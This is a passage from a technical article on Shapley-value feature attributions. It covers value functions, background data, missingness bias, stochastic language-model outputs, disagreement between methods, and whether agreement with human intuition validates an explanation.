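5. **Forecast the total.** Multiply the number of coalitions in one run by (observed standard error / required standard error)². Suppose each pilot run used 2,000 coalitions and had a standard error of 60 dollars, and the decision requires 25. The forecast is 2,000 × 5.76, or about 11,500 coalitions. The ten pilot runs already contain 20,000, and their average has a standard error of about 19 dollars, so no further sampling is necessary.
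6. **Allow a margin.** If the pilot isn't enough, add about 50 per cent to the forecast, because the standard deviation from ten runs is itself uncertain. After the longer run, estimate the standard error again from batches. An analyst who checks repeatedly and stops at the first success may have stopped on a lucky estimate, so one more batch is a useful confirmation.
7. **Plan for the difficult cases.** To explain many predictions, run the pilot on a few dozen varied inputs. Then either set the budget by the hardest of them or apply the stopping rule to each input separately.
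8. **Report the uncertainty.** Give each attribution with its interval, and list features as tied if the difference between them is less than two standard errors. If the decision needs more precision than the available computing time allows, make a weaker claim, such as naming the top five features without ranking them.

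## Which errors remain however many coalitions are sampled?

Sampling more coalitions brings an estimate closer to the Shapley values of the value function the software uses. If that function doesn't match the user's question, or if its values are uncertain, more sampling won't remove the resulting error.

### Marginal and conditional value functions

Suppose a model returns its first feature, so f(x) = x_1, and the second feature is an exact copy of the first in every row of the data. Both features average 0, and both equal 1 for the input being explained. The prediction is 1 and the base value is 0, so the attributions must sum to 1.

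With only the second feature present, a *marginal* value function keeps x_2 = 1, takes x_1 from random background rows and gives an average output of 0. A *conditional* one averages only over matching cases:

v(S) = E( f(X) | X_S = x_S )

Every case with x_2 = 1 also has x_1 = 1, so the average output is now 1.

| Features present | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
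| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the marginal function, the first feature adds 1 and the second adds nothing, whichever joins first, so the Shapley values are 1 and 0. Under the conditional function, whichever feature joins first adds the whole 1, so each gets 0.5. Both answers have the right sum, and the software can calculate them exactly because there are only four coalitions.

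Partly correlated features give intermediate results. If the two features follow a standard normal distribution with correlation ρ, and both equal 1, the conditional attributions are 1 − ρ/2 and ρ/2. A correlation of 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.4, while the marginal attributions stay at 1 and 0. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two value functions agree in general only when the features are independent.

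The argument for the marginal function is that the model never uses the second feature. A customer told that this feature contributed half of the result might try to change it, but the output would stay the same. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, criticise conditional values for crediting features that the model doesn't use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020), in *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI*, also defend the marginal version. They argue that replacing a feature's value is an intervention on the model's input, so what that value normally indicates about the other features is irrelevant.

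The argument for the conditional function is that marginal values depend on the model's outputs for inputs that never occur. A second model, 10x_1 − 9x_2, returns the same output as the first on every real input, because the two features are always equal. Its marginal attributions are 10 and −9, but its conditional attributions are still 0.5 each. A scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease would not want the answer to depend on which formula training produced.

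In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude from two applications that neither the marginal nor the conditional function is right in general. The marginal function is true to the model, and the conditional function is true to the data. An auditor may need both. If a lending model uses postcodes but not ethnicity, the marginal attribution for ethnicity is zero, but the conditional attribution can show that postcodes act as a proxy for it.

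Conditional values are also harder to obtain. With twelve independent features that are each equally likely to be yes or no, only one row in 4,096 matches a given customer on all twelve, so a dataset of 10,000 rows would contain two or three matches. The software therefore has to estimate the conditional averages with a second model, and sampling more coalitions doesn't correct that model's errors.

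*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third value function, based on what would happen to the absent features if someone set the present ones to their values. The attributions then depend on why the two features match. If the first feature is a copy of the second, setting the second to 1 also sets the first, and the attributions are 0.5 each. If the second is a copy of the first, or both are copies of something else, setting the second does not change the first, and the attributions are 1 and 0. The data look the same in all three cases, so the analyst has to get the causal structure from another source.

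### The size and choice of the background data

Even after the analyst has chosen the marginal function, the attributions depend on which rows supply the absent values. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) gives the example of a model that adds four inputs, set to 1, 2, 3 and 4. With a single background row of zeros, the attributions are 1, 2, 3 and 4. With background values drawn at random between 0 and 10, the base value is 20.36 and the attributions are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. In both cases, the base value and the attributions sum to the prediction of 10, apart from rounding.

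The two sets of attributions differ mostly because they use different baselines. The first compares the inputs with zero, and the second compares them with typical values, which are higher. The second set also has a sampling error. The average of the whole range is 5, so a background with that average would give −4, −3, −2 and −1. This error comes entirely from the background rows, since the model has no interactions and coalition sampling adds no noise.

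The size of such an error is easy to predict for a feature with a constant slope. If the loan rises by 20 cents for each dollar of income, and incomes have a standard deviation of 20,000 dollars, then K random background rows give income's attribution a standard error of

0.2 × 20,000 / √K

With 100 rows, the error is 400 dollars. Reducing it to 100 dollars takes 1,600 rows, and evaluating every coalition would not reduce it.

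*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of background rows matters for trained models. Across four datasets and several types of model, the researchers explained each prediction five times, each time with a different set of 100 background rows, a number that SHAP's own tutorials often use. The clearest results come from a credit dataset with ten features and a neural network designed for tables. The top feature differed in 42.9 per cent of comparisons between two runs for the same customer.

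KernelSHAP could use up to 1,024 coalitions in this experiment, which covers every coalition of ten features, so the instability probably comes from the background rows. Hwang and colleagues are more cautious about the study as a whole, because they could not control the coalition sampling on a dataset with 16 features. On that dataset and a small medical one, the usual top feature stayed the same in about 96 to 97 per cent of runs with the same kind of network, so the instability varies a great deal between applications. A confident prediction does not guarantee a stable explanation. On the credit dataset, explanations of confident predictions were sometimes less stable than those of uncertain ones.

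An analyst can make the results more stable by summarising the background data with *k-means*, which groups similar rows and replaces each group with its average. But this changes the value function. Suppose a bank lends 10,000 dollars to anyone who earns more than 60,000, and the background contains two people who earn 20,000 and 80,000. The average loan is 5,000 dollars. If k-means merges them into one person who earns 50,000, the average loan falls to zero.

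Hwang and colleagues found large differences of this kind on the credit dataset. They compared each explanation with one that used the full training data as background, and counted how often the top three features differed by more than a baseline for randomly perturbed rankings. For a decision tree, the difference exceeded the baseline in 89 per cent of comparisons when the background came from k-means, and in 6 per cent when it was random rows. The k-means explanations changed little from run to run, so repeating them would have given the analyst false confidence.

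Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, also found that larger backgrounds gave more stable attributions and rankings, though they tested only one dataset and one model. They recommend using as many rows as possible, even the whole training set. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of rows, so the analyst can time a trial with 100 rows to estimate how many are practical.

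To find out whether more rows or more coalitions would help, an analyst can run two small experiments:

1. Keep the background rows fixed and change the random seed for coalitions. The spread of each attribution is the coalition error.
2. Draw new background rows for each run as well. The spread now includes both errors, and their variances add.

Suppose the first experiment gives a standard deviation of 60 dollars and the second gives 100. The background then contributes √(100² − 60²) = 80 dollars. Quadrupling either the coalitions or the background rows requires four times as many model runs, but quadrupling the coalitions would reduce the total only from 100 to 85 dollars, while quadrupling the rows would reduce it to 72. If the model has few enough features, evaluating every coalition removes the coalition sampling error, and any variation between runs with different background rows is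 then due to the background alone.

### Inputs that the model never meets

Masking features can create inputs unlike anything in the training data. A marginal value function might combine one customer's age of 19 with another's 30 years of employment. For images, software often replaces the masked parts with black squares. The model still returns an output, but it wasn't trained to give sensible outputs for such inputs.

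Researchers call the resulting systematic distortion *missingness bias*. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives an example from brain scans. A classifier correctly finds a tumour in the full image, but blacking out irrelevant areas changes its answer to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. An attribution method would count this change as evidence that the irrelevant areas matter.

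Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on clean inputs. If q_c is the share of masked inputs that the model assigns to class c, and p_c is the share of clean inputs, the measure is

Σ q_c × ln(q_c / p_c)

Suppose the model predicts a tumour for 50 per cent of clean scans but only 20 per cent of masked ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the masked shares from the clean ones is then 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.19. It would be zero if the shares were identical.

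A result of zero doesn't prove that masking is harmless. If masking changes 100 predictions from tumour to healthy and another 100 from healthy to tumour, the share of each prediction stays the same. A high result can also be a false alarm. If 40 per cent of patients have tumours and the software masks the entire scan, the best single guess is "healthy" for everyone, which gives a result of 0.51. A more direct additional test is to mask only areas that a specialist considers irrelevant and see whether the prediction changes.

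Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias by adjusting the model's output scores, without changing the model itself. Their method, MCal, multiplies the vector of class scores by a matrix and adds a constant to each class. It learns these numbers from pairs of clean and masked inputs, so that the adjusted prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the clean one. For a model with two classes, this takes only six numbers. Separate adjustments for different amounts of masking work better than one adjustment for all.

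The researchers tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. In one of the image results, MCal reduced a model's bias from 0.17 to 0.009. Retraining the model on masked inputs worked better on the brain scans, reducing the bias to 0.0007, but MCal often did better elsewhere. Built-in support for missing values did not reliably reduce the bias, and XGBoost's made it worse on two of the tabular datasets.

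With MCal, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest on the brain scans also preserved the model's prediction better on their own. But MCal's training rewards the classifier for predicting a tumour even when the tumour itself is masked, although a good classifier should then become less sure that there is one. MCal also changes the model, so the attributions explain the hospital's actual predictions only if the hospital uses the adjusted version.

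### Models with random outputs

A language model can return a different answer each time it receives the same input, so a coalition has a distribution of possible values rather than a single value. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines how this affects Shapley values.

The sum is the first thing to fail. Each coalition's value appears in the calculation for several features, with a plus sign in some places and a minus sign in others. These terms cancel only if the value is the same each time. Suppose a prompt has two features, and the model's answer scores 0.2 with neither, 0.4 with the second alone and 1.0 with both. With the first alone, it scores 0.7 on one call and 0.5 on the next. If the software uses 0.7 for the first feature's attribution and 0.5 for the second's, the attributions are

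φ_1 = ½ × (0.7 − 0.2) + ½ × (1.0 − 0.4) = 0.55

φ_2 = ½ × (0.4 − 0.2) + ½ × (1.0 − 0.5) = 0.35

They sum to 0.90, although the score rose by only 0.80.

Naudot and colleagues prove that storing the first answer for each coalition and reusing it restores the correct sum. If the software stores 0.7, the attributions are 0.55 and 0.25. If it stores 0.5, they are 0.45 and 0.35. Both pairs sum to exactly 0.80, so checking the sum no longer reveals the randomness, but the attributions still depend on which random answer was stored.

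Averaging several calls per coalition reduces the noise. With 25 calls, the standard error of a coalition's value is a fifth of its size with one call. The sum still won't be exact if the software calculates a new average each time it needs the value. Storing the average and reusing it reduces the noise and makes the sum exact, but requires 25 calls for every coalition.

The llmSHAP study also considers two methods that need fewer calls, leave-one-out and a sliding window. The sliding window calculates Shapley values within small groups of neighbouring features while keeping all other features present, then averages the results. The table shows the number of calls for ten features, with one call per evaluation.

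| Method | Calls to the model | Correct sum guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| All coalitions, new call each time | 10,240 | No |
| All coalitions, stored answers | 1,024 | Yes |
| Sliding window of three, stored answers | At most 64 | No |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | No |

The sliding window has an error that would remain even with a perfectly predictable model. In one of the paper's examples, the window's attributions sum to 1.25 instead of 2, the value of the full set of features. Two interchangeable features also get different amounts.

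Naudot and colleagues compared the methods on prompts that listed a patient's symptoms and asked GPT-4.1 mini for the likely disease. They scored each coalition by how similar its answer was to the answer for the full list. The version with stored answers stayed closest to the version with new calls as the number of symptoms varied, while leave-one-out fluctuated most. But the version with new calls was the reference, and its results varied randomly, so that noise could account for part of any difference.

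Adding an irrelevant feature, such as a meaningless sentence in the prompt, is a simple way to gauge the noise. Naudot and colleagues' proof that a feature with no effect gets zero attribution applies only if the observed scores are identical with and without it. When answers are random, the scores rarely match, even if the software stores the answers, because the coalitions with and without the feature come from separate calls. The size of this feature's attribution therefore roughly indicates how much of the other attributions could be noise. Repeating the whole calculation without the stored answers gives a better estimate.

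Programs other than language models can also have random outputs. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) studies a program that chooses investments in a simulated market. One component predicts future returns, and Alzahrani replaced three of its outputs with better versions, in all eight possible combinations. The value of each combination was the improvement in the *Sharpe ratio*, which divides the average return by its volatility. Testing every combination eliminated coalition sampling error, but the values were still uncertain because each was an average over only six simulations with different random seeds.

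| Output replaced | Shapley value | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average returns | 0.080 | −0.098 to 0.258 |
| Simulated scenarios | 0.139 | 0.053 to 0.225 |
| Covariance of returns | −0.001 | −0.003 to 0.001 |

The three values add up to exactly 0.218, the improvement from replacing everything, but Alzahrani calls this exactness "combinatorial rather than statistical". We can't tell from the data whether better average returns helped, because the interval for their value includes zero. Narrowing its margin from 0.178 to 0.08 would take about 30 simulations instead of six.

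### Why methods disagree, and what agreement proves

Analysts sometimes run several attribution methods and trust the result if they agree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2024) examined how often they do. According to Sarpong and Commey, it compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. At a correlation of 0.5, two explanations rank about one in three pairs of features in opposite orders, if the attributions are roughly normally distributed.

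How much two explanations disagree depends on the measure. Those used by Krishna and colleagues include *feature agreement*, the share of top features that the two explanations have in common, and *rank agreement*, which also requires those features to be in the same positions. If one method's top three features are income, debts and age, and another's are debts, income and savings, their feature agreement is two thirds and their rank agreement is zero.

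Some disagreement is inevitable because the methods calculate different things. Shapley values, leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients each produced a different set of shares for the three men, and more sampling cannot remove these differences. Sarpong and Commey trace many such conflicts to choices that users rarely see, such as the value function or the baseline.

Random error accounts for part of the remaining disagreement between methods. Hwang and colleagues show two SHAP explanations of the same loan refusal, from the same model, that share none of their top three features. One lists the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, and the other lists savings, checking account and credit history. An analyst should therefore run each method several times before concluding that two methods disagree. If two runs of one method differ as much as runs of different methods do, the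 analyst can learn little about the methods from comparing them.

Agreement between methods can be just as misleading. In the example where f(x) = x_1, leave-one-out with the absent feature set to its average, Integrated Gradients from a baseline of averages, and marginal Shapley values all give the first feature 1 and the second 0. They agree because the model is linear and all three treat the features as if they could vary separately. None of them shows what the second feature reveals about the output. For the brain scans, LIME and SHAP can both highlight irrelevant areas because both rely on the classifier's distorted outputs for masked images.

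Agreement is more informative when two programs are supposed to calculate the same numbers. KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP should give matching attributions when they use the same trees, output scale, background rows and marginal value function. If they differ by much more than KernelSHAP's standard error, at least one program has a bug or their settings differ. If they match, the analyst can be fairly confident in the calculation, but still has to decide whether a marginal value function and those background rows suit the user's question.

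## Does agreement with human intuition show that an explanation is right?

People can compare an attribution only with what they already believe about the model. Their judgement is a useful check if they know exactly how the model works, but then they hardly need the explanation. Otherwise, a match may only mean that the attribution looks like what they hoped to see. The main experiments on SHAP and human intuition tested people who knew exactly how the model worked.

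### The 2017 user study

Lundberg and Lee recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They gave 30 people a rule that sets a sickness score at 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if neither. The participants divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms. Fifty-two people answered another problem, the story of the three men who earn 5 dollars.

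Lundberg and Lee treated the most common answer to each problem as the human explanation and compared it with the explanations from SHAP and LIME. For the problem about the three men, they also compared it with DeepLIFT, a method that traces the change from a reference output back through a neural network. They report that SHAP matched the human explanations much more closely than the other methods did.

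The sickness score is easy to work by hand. A fever that joins first raises the score from 0 to 5. A fever that joins after the cough lowers it from 5 to 2. The Shapley value of the fever is therefore

(5 − 3) / 2 = 1

and the cough also gets 1. Other methods give very different numbers for the same patient:

| Method | Fever | Cough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, compared with a healthy patient | 1 | 1 | 2 |
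| Leave-one-out | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| LIME-style regression, weight halved for each absent symptom | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.67 |
| Shapley values, compared with a mixed population | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

The last row uses a background in which half the patients have a fever and, independently, half have a cough. The average score is then 3, so a score of 2 is below average and both symptoms get negative attributions. The formula and the model are the same as in the first row, so people's agreement with attributions of 1 and 1 supports SHAP only in combination with a healthy baseline, which was the obvious choice given the story.

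The sickness score is also an easy test to pass. The two symptoms play identical roles, so any method that treats them alike and gets the total right must give each a value of 1. The example of the three men is a harder test because the Shapley values of $3 and $2 differ from the results of two other ways to split the money. Splitting it equally between the two men who scored gives each $2.50, and splitting it in proportion to their scores gives $2.78 and $2.22.

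Using only the most common answer hides disagreement among the participants. If 12 of the 30 had given one answer and the other 18 had each given a different one, the 12 participants' answer would have counted as the human explanation.

### Twelve more cases in 2019

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, repeated the exercise with 33 people in the United States and four small decision trees. Each tree gave a sickness score. A fever and a cough added 2 points each, a headache added nothing, and three of the trees also gave a bonus of 6 points for certain combinations:

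| Tree | When the bonus applies | Score with a cough only | Score with fever and cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUM | Never | 2 | 4 |
| AND | Both symptoms | 2 | 10 |
| OR | At least one symptom | 8 | 10 |
| XOR | Exactly one symptom | 8 | 4 |

The paper's printed rule for OR gives the bonus only when exactly one symptom is present. That is XOR, so the table uses the usual meaning of OR.

For each tree, the participants explained the scores of three patients: one with only a headache, one with a cough and a headache, and one with all three symptoms. The researchers took the most popular answer for each of the twelve cases and added up the absolute differences between it and each method's attributions. According to the paper's text, every method based on Shapley values agreed with people in all twelve cases, though a figure caption describes the agreement as "nearly perfect". Saabas values, which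 follow a single path through the tree, disagreed with people in three cases.

Most of the twelve cases were easy. The patient with only a headache scores 0 on every tree, so there is nothing to divide. The patient with a cough and a headache has only one symptom that counts. When all three symptoms are present, the fever and the cough again play identical roles. Someone who divided the score equally among the symptoms that count would match the Shapley values in all twelve cases. The study is therefore good evidence against Saabas values, which can treat identical features differently, but it gives no reason to prefer the Shapley formula to an equal split. In the two studies, only the example of the three men gives such a reason.

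The 2019 study offers some support for local accuracy. Participants could enter any numbers, and their most common answers added up to the score, or very nearly. The task may partly explain this, since someone who has to allocate blame for a score of 10 will naturally look for parts that add up to 10.

### What the participants knew, and what they judged

Lundberg and Lee base their test on the stated premise that good explanations should match those of "humans who understand that model". The participants in both studies understood the models because the researchers used simple rules. Nobody understands a model with a thousand trees in the same way. A loan officer looking at an attribution from the bank's model can say how a sensible lender would weigh income and debts, but the model may weigh them differently.

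The small examples also leave out most of the problems that arise in practice. With two or three features, the software can evaluate every coalition, so there is no sampling error. In the 2019 study, the background patients were healthy and their symptoms were independent, so marginal and conditional value functions gave the same answer. A method that passes these tests can still fail on a model with thirty correlated features.

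The participants were also judging fair shares when they divided money among three men or blame between two symptoms. A doctor deciding whether to treat the fever needs to know how the score will change without it. The score would rise from 2 to 5, as leave-one-out's −3 correctly indicates, whereas an attribution of +1 suggests that it would fall. If Lundberg and Lee had asked their participants what the score would be without the fever, anyone who understood the rule would have answered 5, and leave-one-out would have been the method that agreed with intuition.

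Programmers looking for a fault often want to know which input to change to fix a bad prediction, and a fair division of credit may point them to the wrong input.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that researchers often confuse. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg name Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper among those that do not clearly separate the two.

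They argue that people's opinions of an explanation can never measure its faithfulness, because anyone who knew the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also advise against scoring an explanation by how well it matches reasons that people have written down as correct, because a model's mistakes need explaining too, and a faithful account of a mistake may look nothing like the reasons a person would give.

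Explanations can help people make better decisions without being correct. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlighting looked sensible, and their decisions would improve. But every explanation would be false, because the highlighted words and marks had nothing to do with the prediction.

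In their view, the worst explanation is one that is plausible but unfaithful. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. An obviously absurd explanation would at least make the judge suspicious. Some heat maps for image classifiers are also plausible but unfaithful, and look right even after researchers have randomised the network.

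*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) does report a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness, for explanations that language models wrote about their own answers on two sets of test questions. But the sample was small, and another language model, GPT-4o, judged plausibility by comparing each explanation with a reference answer. Because the explanations were written text, the result is also weak evidence about numerical attributions. Even with a strong correlation, some individual explanations would be convincing but wrong.

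### Are Shapley values the kind of explanation people want?

Whatever the user studies found, Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues question whether Shapley values match the way people explain things in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They cite social science research suggesting that people usually explain why one thing happened *rather than another*. A Shapley explanation compares a prediction with the average prediction, which may not be the comparison the user has in mind. The bank's customer who received 26,000 dollars might want to know why the loan wasn't 30,000, but the attributions explain why it wasn't the average prediction of 20,000, an amount that perhaps no customer ever received.

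People are also selective about causes. One of the paper's examples is a species of beetle that grows long wings only at certain temperatures, and only if it has one of two mutations. People prefer to explain the wings by the temperature, which is necessary, even if they know which mutation the beetle has. If a beetle has one mutation, and we compare it with a beetle that has neither the mutation nor the right temperature, the temperature and the mutation each get a Shapley value of 1/2. If the beetle has both mutations, the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6. This ranking agrees with people's preference, so the objection is weaker in that case, although people would probably still mention only the temperature.

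Kumar and colleagues also show how easily a correct attribution can suggest the wrong action. Suppose a score depends on one feature through

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

and x follows a standard normal distribution. The average score is 0, and someone with x = 1 scores 2, so the feature gets an attribution of +2. The person's x is above average and has a positive attribution, so it seems natural to raise it further. But 2 is the highest possible score, and raising x to 1.5 lowers it to 1.75.

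Their last objection is to the use of intuition itself. They describe fieldwork by Passi and Jackson in a company where managers called a model useful because its most important features matched their business intuition. When other features looked wrong, a data scientist told the managers that models use "a lot of complex math" to find things people may not understand. Because mismatches didn't count against the model, no list of features could have failed the test.

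### Evidence that people trust explanations too easily

Intuition is a useful check only if people notice when something is wrong. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists notice such problems. They gave 11 data scientists a model of census incomes and an explanation tool, either SHAP or a simpler kind of model with its own charts. They had built common problems into the data and the task, such as replacing the ages of 10 per cent of the high earners with 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age.

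Only 4 of the 11 participants noticed anything odd about age. On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they still rated their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5 out of 7. One participant saw that age 38 had the strongest effect and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. The participants who saw these false explanations were about as confident that the explanations were reasonable as those who saw the real ones. But they were less confident in the model, which was the same for both groups. Some of them sensed that something was wrong but blamed the model instead of the charts. One participant found a story to fit the false SHAP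 charts and concluded that they made "actual sense".

The survey participants couldn't explore the data themselves, which may have made the false charts harder to detect. But people who receive an explanation in a report or on a screen often can't explore the data either.

Later research mostly agrees. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites evidence that explanations often make a system seem more reliable, even when the explanations are wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible-sounding written explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. A review, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), describes an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. The review recommends making users answer a question, such as why the system might be wrong, before they can accept its advice.

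In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built an extreme model, which predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7 per cent of the time, but predicting a pass for everybody would have been right 94.8 per cent of the time. The researchers divided 83 people into three groups and asked them to judge eight candidates with the model's help. The first group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the model. The second also saw accuracy figures. The third saw all of this, plus profiles of similar candidates and charts of the candidate's features.

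The people who saw the most information agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent in the other two groups. They also trusted it more, with an average rating of 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the group that saw the least. Nobody fully worked out how the model made its predictions.

All the extra information was accurate, but none of it showed which features the model used. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have revealed the model's reliance on race and gender, so the experiment is not an argument against attributions. It shows that explanatory detail can persuade people without telling them anything about the model's reasoning. An analyst should therefore not treat users' approval as evidence that an explanation is correct.

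Explanations don't always increase trust. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the prediction. Participants who saw explanations with a range of values relied on the system more than participants who saw no explanation, but explanations with a single value had no statistically significant effect. When the researchers hid key features from the participants, the effect of the ranges also disappeared.

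### Intuition as a test of communication

A good reply to Jacovi and Goldberg is that explanations exist for people to use, so one that people misread has failed, however faithful it is. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients correctly gives the first man all 5 dollars, but most readers will conclude that the second man's four correct answers were worthless. If a method is meant to show shares of credit, the 2017 study is a fair test of it, and the result for the three men counts in SHAP's favour.

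Asking people to use an explanation is a better test of how well it communicates than asking them whether it looks right. Jacovi and Goldberg mention a test in which people see only the input and the explanation and have to predict the model's decision. The researcher then compares their predictions with the model's actual decisions, so a convincing but misleading explanation gets a low score.

The sickness score shows how much the choice of test matters. If people were given the attributions of 1 for the fever and 1 for the cough, but not the rule, and were asked for the score without the fever, most would probably subtract 1 from 2 and answer 1. The model returns 5, so the attribution that people found most natural when they knew the rule would mislead anyone who didn't know it.

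*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives a reason for this gap. People explain things for several purposes, such as teaching, assigning blame, checking someone else's understanding and persuading. A plausible explanation is enough for persuasion, but the other purposes also depend on whether it is true. The paper therefore treats pursuing plausibility for its own sake as an ethical issue.

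### What to conclude from a match or a mismatch

When people know the model's whole rule, a mismatch with their intuition is strong evidence that the explanation is wrong. If software meant to calculate Shapley values from a healthy baseline returns −3 and −3 for the sickness score, it has a bug or is calculating something else. A match on several such examples, including some with features that play unequal roles, shows that the method divides credit in a way people understand.

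A match with intuition is much weaker evidence when nobody fully understands the model. Suppose experts review 1,000 explanations, of which 100 are faulty. They judge 90 per cent of the correct ones reasonable, but also 60 per cent of the faulty ones, because many faults leave the expected features near the top of the ranking.

| Explanation | Looks reasonable | Looks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 810 | 90 |
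| Faulty | 60 | 40 |

Among the 870 that look reasonable, 7 per cent are faulty, which is only slightly better than the original 10 per cent. Among the 130 that look wrong, 31 per cent are faulty. A mismatch is therefore a good reason to investigate, but in this example 90 of the 130 explanations that look wrong accurately describe a model that does something unexpected. An analyst who rejected all 130 would lose those 90 in order to remove 40 faulty ones.

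The 60 per cent matters most in this calculation. If experts accepted faulty explanations as often as correct ones, as the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' survey seemed to do, their approval would not help the analyst judge whether an explanation is correct. Experts are harder to fool if they write down what they expect before they see the attribution, and the analyst can then score how well the two agree.

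When an attribution doesn't match intuition, the analyst should first repeat the calculation and check the feature labels, since rearranged names lowered data scientists' confidence in a model that had not changed. If the attribution stays the same, the analyst should then change the surprising feature and see whether the prediction changes. For the classifier that seemed to recognise wolves by the snow, the analyst could put the same animal on grass and run the model again. If the prediction changes to a husky, the explanation was right and the fault is in the classifier.

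## How can domain knowledge be turned into a test?

Domain knowledge becomes a test when experts write down what they expect before seeing any explanation, and the analyst then counts how often each explanation matches those expectations. The expectations only need to be better than guesses and specific enough for an explanation to contradict, so nobody has to know the right attribution.

Experts need to record their guesses before they see the attributions, because almost any list of sensible features looks right in hindsight. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, clinicians who treat heart disease looked at SHAP charts and then gave their opinions. One said of a blood marker's importance, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance", but nobody had recorded a guess beforehand.

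*SIM-Shapley* (2025), which proposes a faster Shapley estimator, has a similar weakness. An emergency physician confirmed that the features the method ranked highest for predicting deaths in hospital were plausible. But the researchers had limited the data to 56 variables that emergency departments commonly use, such as age, vital signs and existing illnesses, so the physician might well have approved a random selection of these.

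### A procedure

1. Draw at least 30 inputs at random, so that nobody can pick the ones that are easy to explain. Keep the cases that the model gets wrong.
2. Write down the attribution method, its settings and the scoring rules.
3. Show the expert each input, the model's prediction and the comparison that the attributions will make, such as with the average customer, because the signs depend on it.
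4. Collect the expert's expectations and save a dated copy.
5. Calculate the attributions. For the same inputs, add a random ranking and a simple baseline such as leave-one-out.
6. Replace the methods' names with codes before anyone scores the results. If the rules are precise enough, a program can do the scoring.

For the bank's customer, the expert might write expectations of four kinds:

| Expectation | Example | Counts as a match if |
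|---|---|---|
| Sign | Debts lower the loan | The attribution for debts is negative |
| Leading features | Income, debts and three others matter most | Scored by the number that appear in the method's top five |
| No effect | The weekday of the application is irrelevant | Its attribution is below 1 per cent of the total of all absolute attributions |
| Matched pair | The same customer has 10,000 dollars more debt | The attribution for debts falls, and no other moves by more than 100 dollars |

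Matched pairs are especially useful because the model's output provides a check. Suppose the extra debt reduces the predicted loan from 26,000 to 24,000 dollars. If the attributions have local accuracy, their total must fall by 2,000. With a marginal value function and no interactions, the attribution for debts accounts for the whole change. If income's attribution also moves by much more than its sampling error, income and debts interact in the model. If the extra debt raises the predicted loan, the expert disagrees with the model itself, whatever the attributions are.

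### How much agreement would chance produce?

Suppose the expert names 5 of 20 features, and the analyst compares them with the method's top five. A random ranking would match 5 × 5/20 = 1.25 of them on average. The probability of exactly k matches is

C(5, k) × C(15, 5 − k) / C(20, 5)

| Matches | Probability by chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.194 |
| 1 | 0.440 |
| 2 | 0.293 |
| 3 | 0.068 |
| 4 | 0.005 |
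| 5 | 0.00006 |

A random ranking would therefore produce three or more matches with a probability of about 0.073, or once in 14 cases. Three matches out of five in a single case are thus weak evidence. If the model had only ten features, the probability would be one half.

Averaging over many inputs gives stronger evidence. The number of chance matches has a standard deviation of 0.86, so an average over 30 independent customers has a standard error of 0.86/√30 = 0.16. An average overlap of 2 would be almost five standard errors above the 1.25 expected by chance.

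However, the customers may not be independent. If the expert lists income and debts for everyone, and the method ranks income and debts highly for everyone, each new customer mostly repeats the same agreement. When the overlaps of any two customers have a correlation of ρ, n customers are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 30 customers and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. The standard error rises to 0.49, and an average overlap of 2 is only 1.5 standard errors above chance.

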